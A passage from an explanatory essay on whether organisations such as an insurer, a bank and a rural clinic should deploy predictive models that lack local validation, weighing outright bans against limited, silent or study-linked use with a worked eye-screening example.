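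However, the insurer's records may not be good enough to test the model. As with rejected job applicants, the insurer may never have learned whether the claims that didn't look suspicious were fraudulent. It would have to investigate a random sample of those claims before it could say how well the model works.

Dividing the duties by control suits all three cases best, but the division differs in each. The bank can do most of the work itself, the clinic can do very little, and the insurer has to produce evidence that nobody has yet.

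### Should anyone deploy a model without the evidence?

When a model informs decisions that can seriously harm people, it should usually not be used in a new setting without being tested there. Horiuchi would require validation for the actual use, independent review and a way to challenge the result whenever an inference about someone's mental state affects a major decision about work, credit, insurance or health care. The same reasoning applies to a sepsis model, because a patient can't know that nobody has tested it.

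A ban can also do harm. Suppose only half of the clinic's patients with diabetes travel to a specialist for screening, so five of the ten with serious eye disease get a diagnosis. Suppose the software would catch only 70% of cases at this clinic. If the clinic used it for everyone in place of the specialist, it would find seven of the ten cases but wrongly reassure one or two patients whom the specialist would have diagnosed. If the clinic offered it only to patients who wouldn't travel anyway, it would find three or four of the five undiagnosed cases, and the specialist would still screen everyone else. Cautious use of an imperfectly tested model can therefore be better than no use, although the clinic would have to tell patients that a negative result doesn't rule out disease.

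The reason for the missing evidence should also affect the answer.

- If the vendor refuses to disclose its results or forbids testing, the deployer shouldn't use the model. Allowing the use would reward the refusal.
- If the deployer has too few cases, it could use the model for a limited period while it keeps its existing safeguards and contributes its results to a shared study. Permission should end on a fixed date unless the study supports the use.
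- If nobody has tried the model for this purpose, the deployer can run it silently first. A silent trial exposes nobody to the model's mistakes, so a lack of evidence is no reason to forbid one.
- If the deployer would never learn the correct answers, as with rejected job applicants, it should let the model decide nothing alone.

A strict requirement would burden small deployers most, so regulators who impose one should also arrange funding for shared tests. Otherwise, patients in rural areas may lose access to models that would have helped them.
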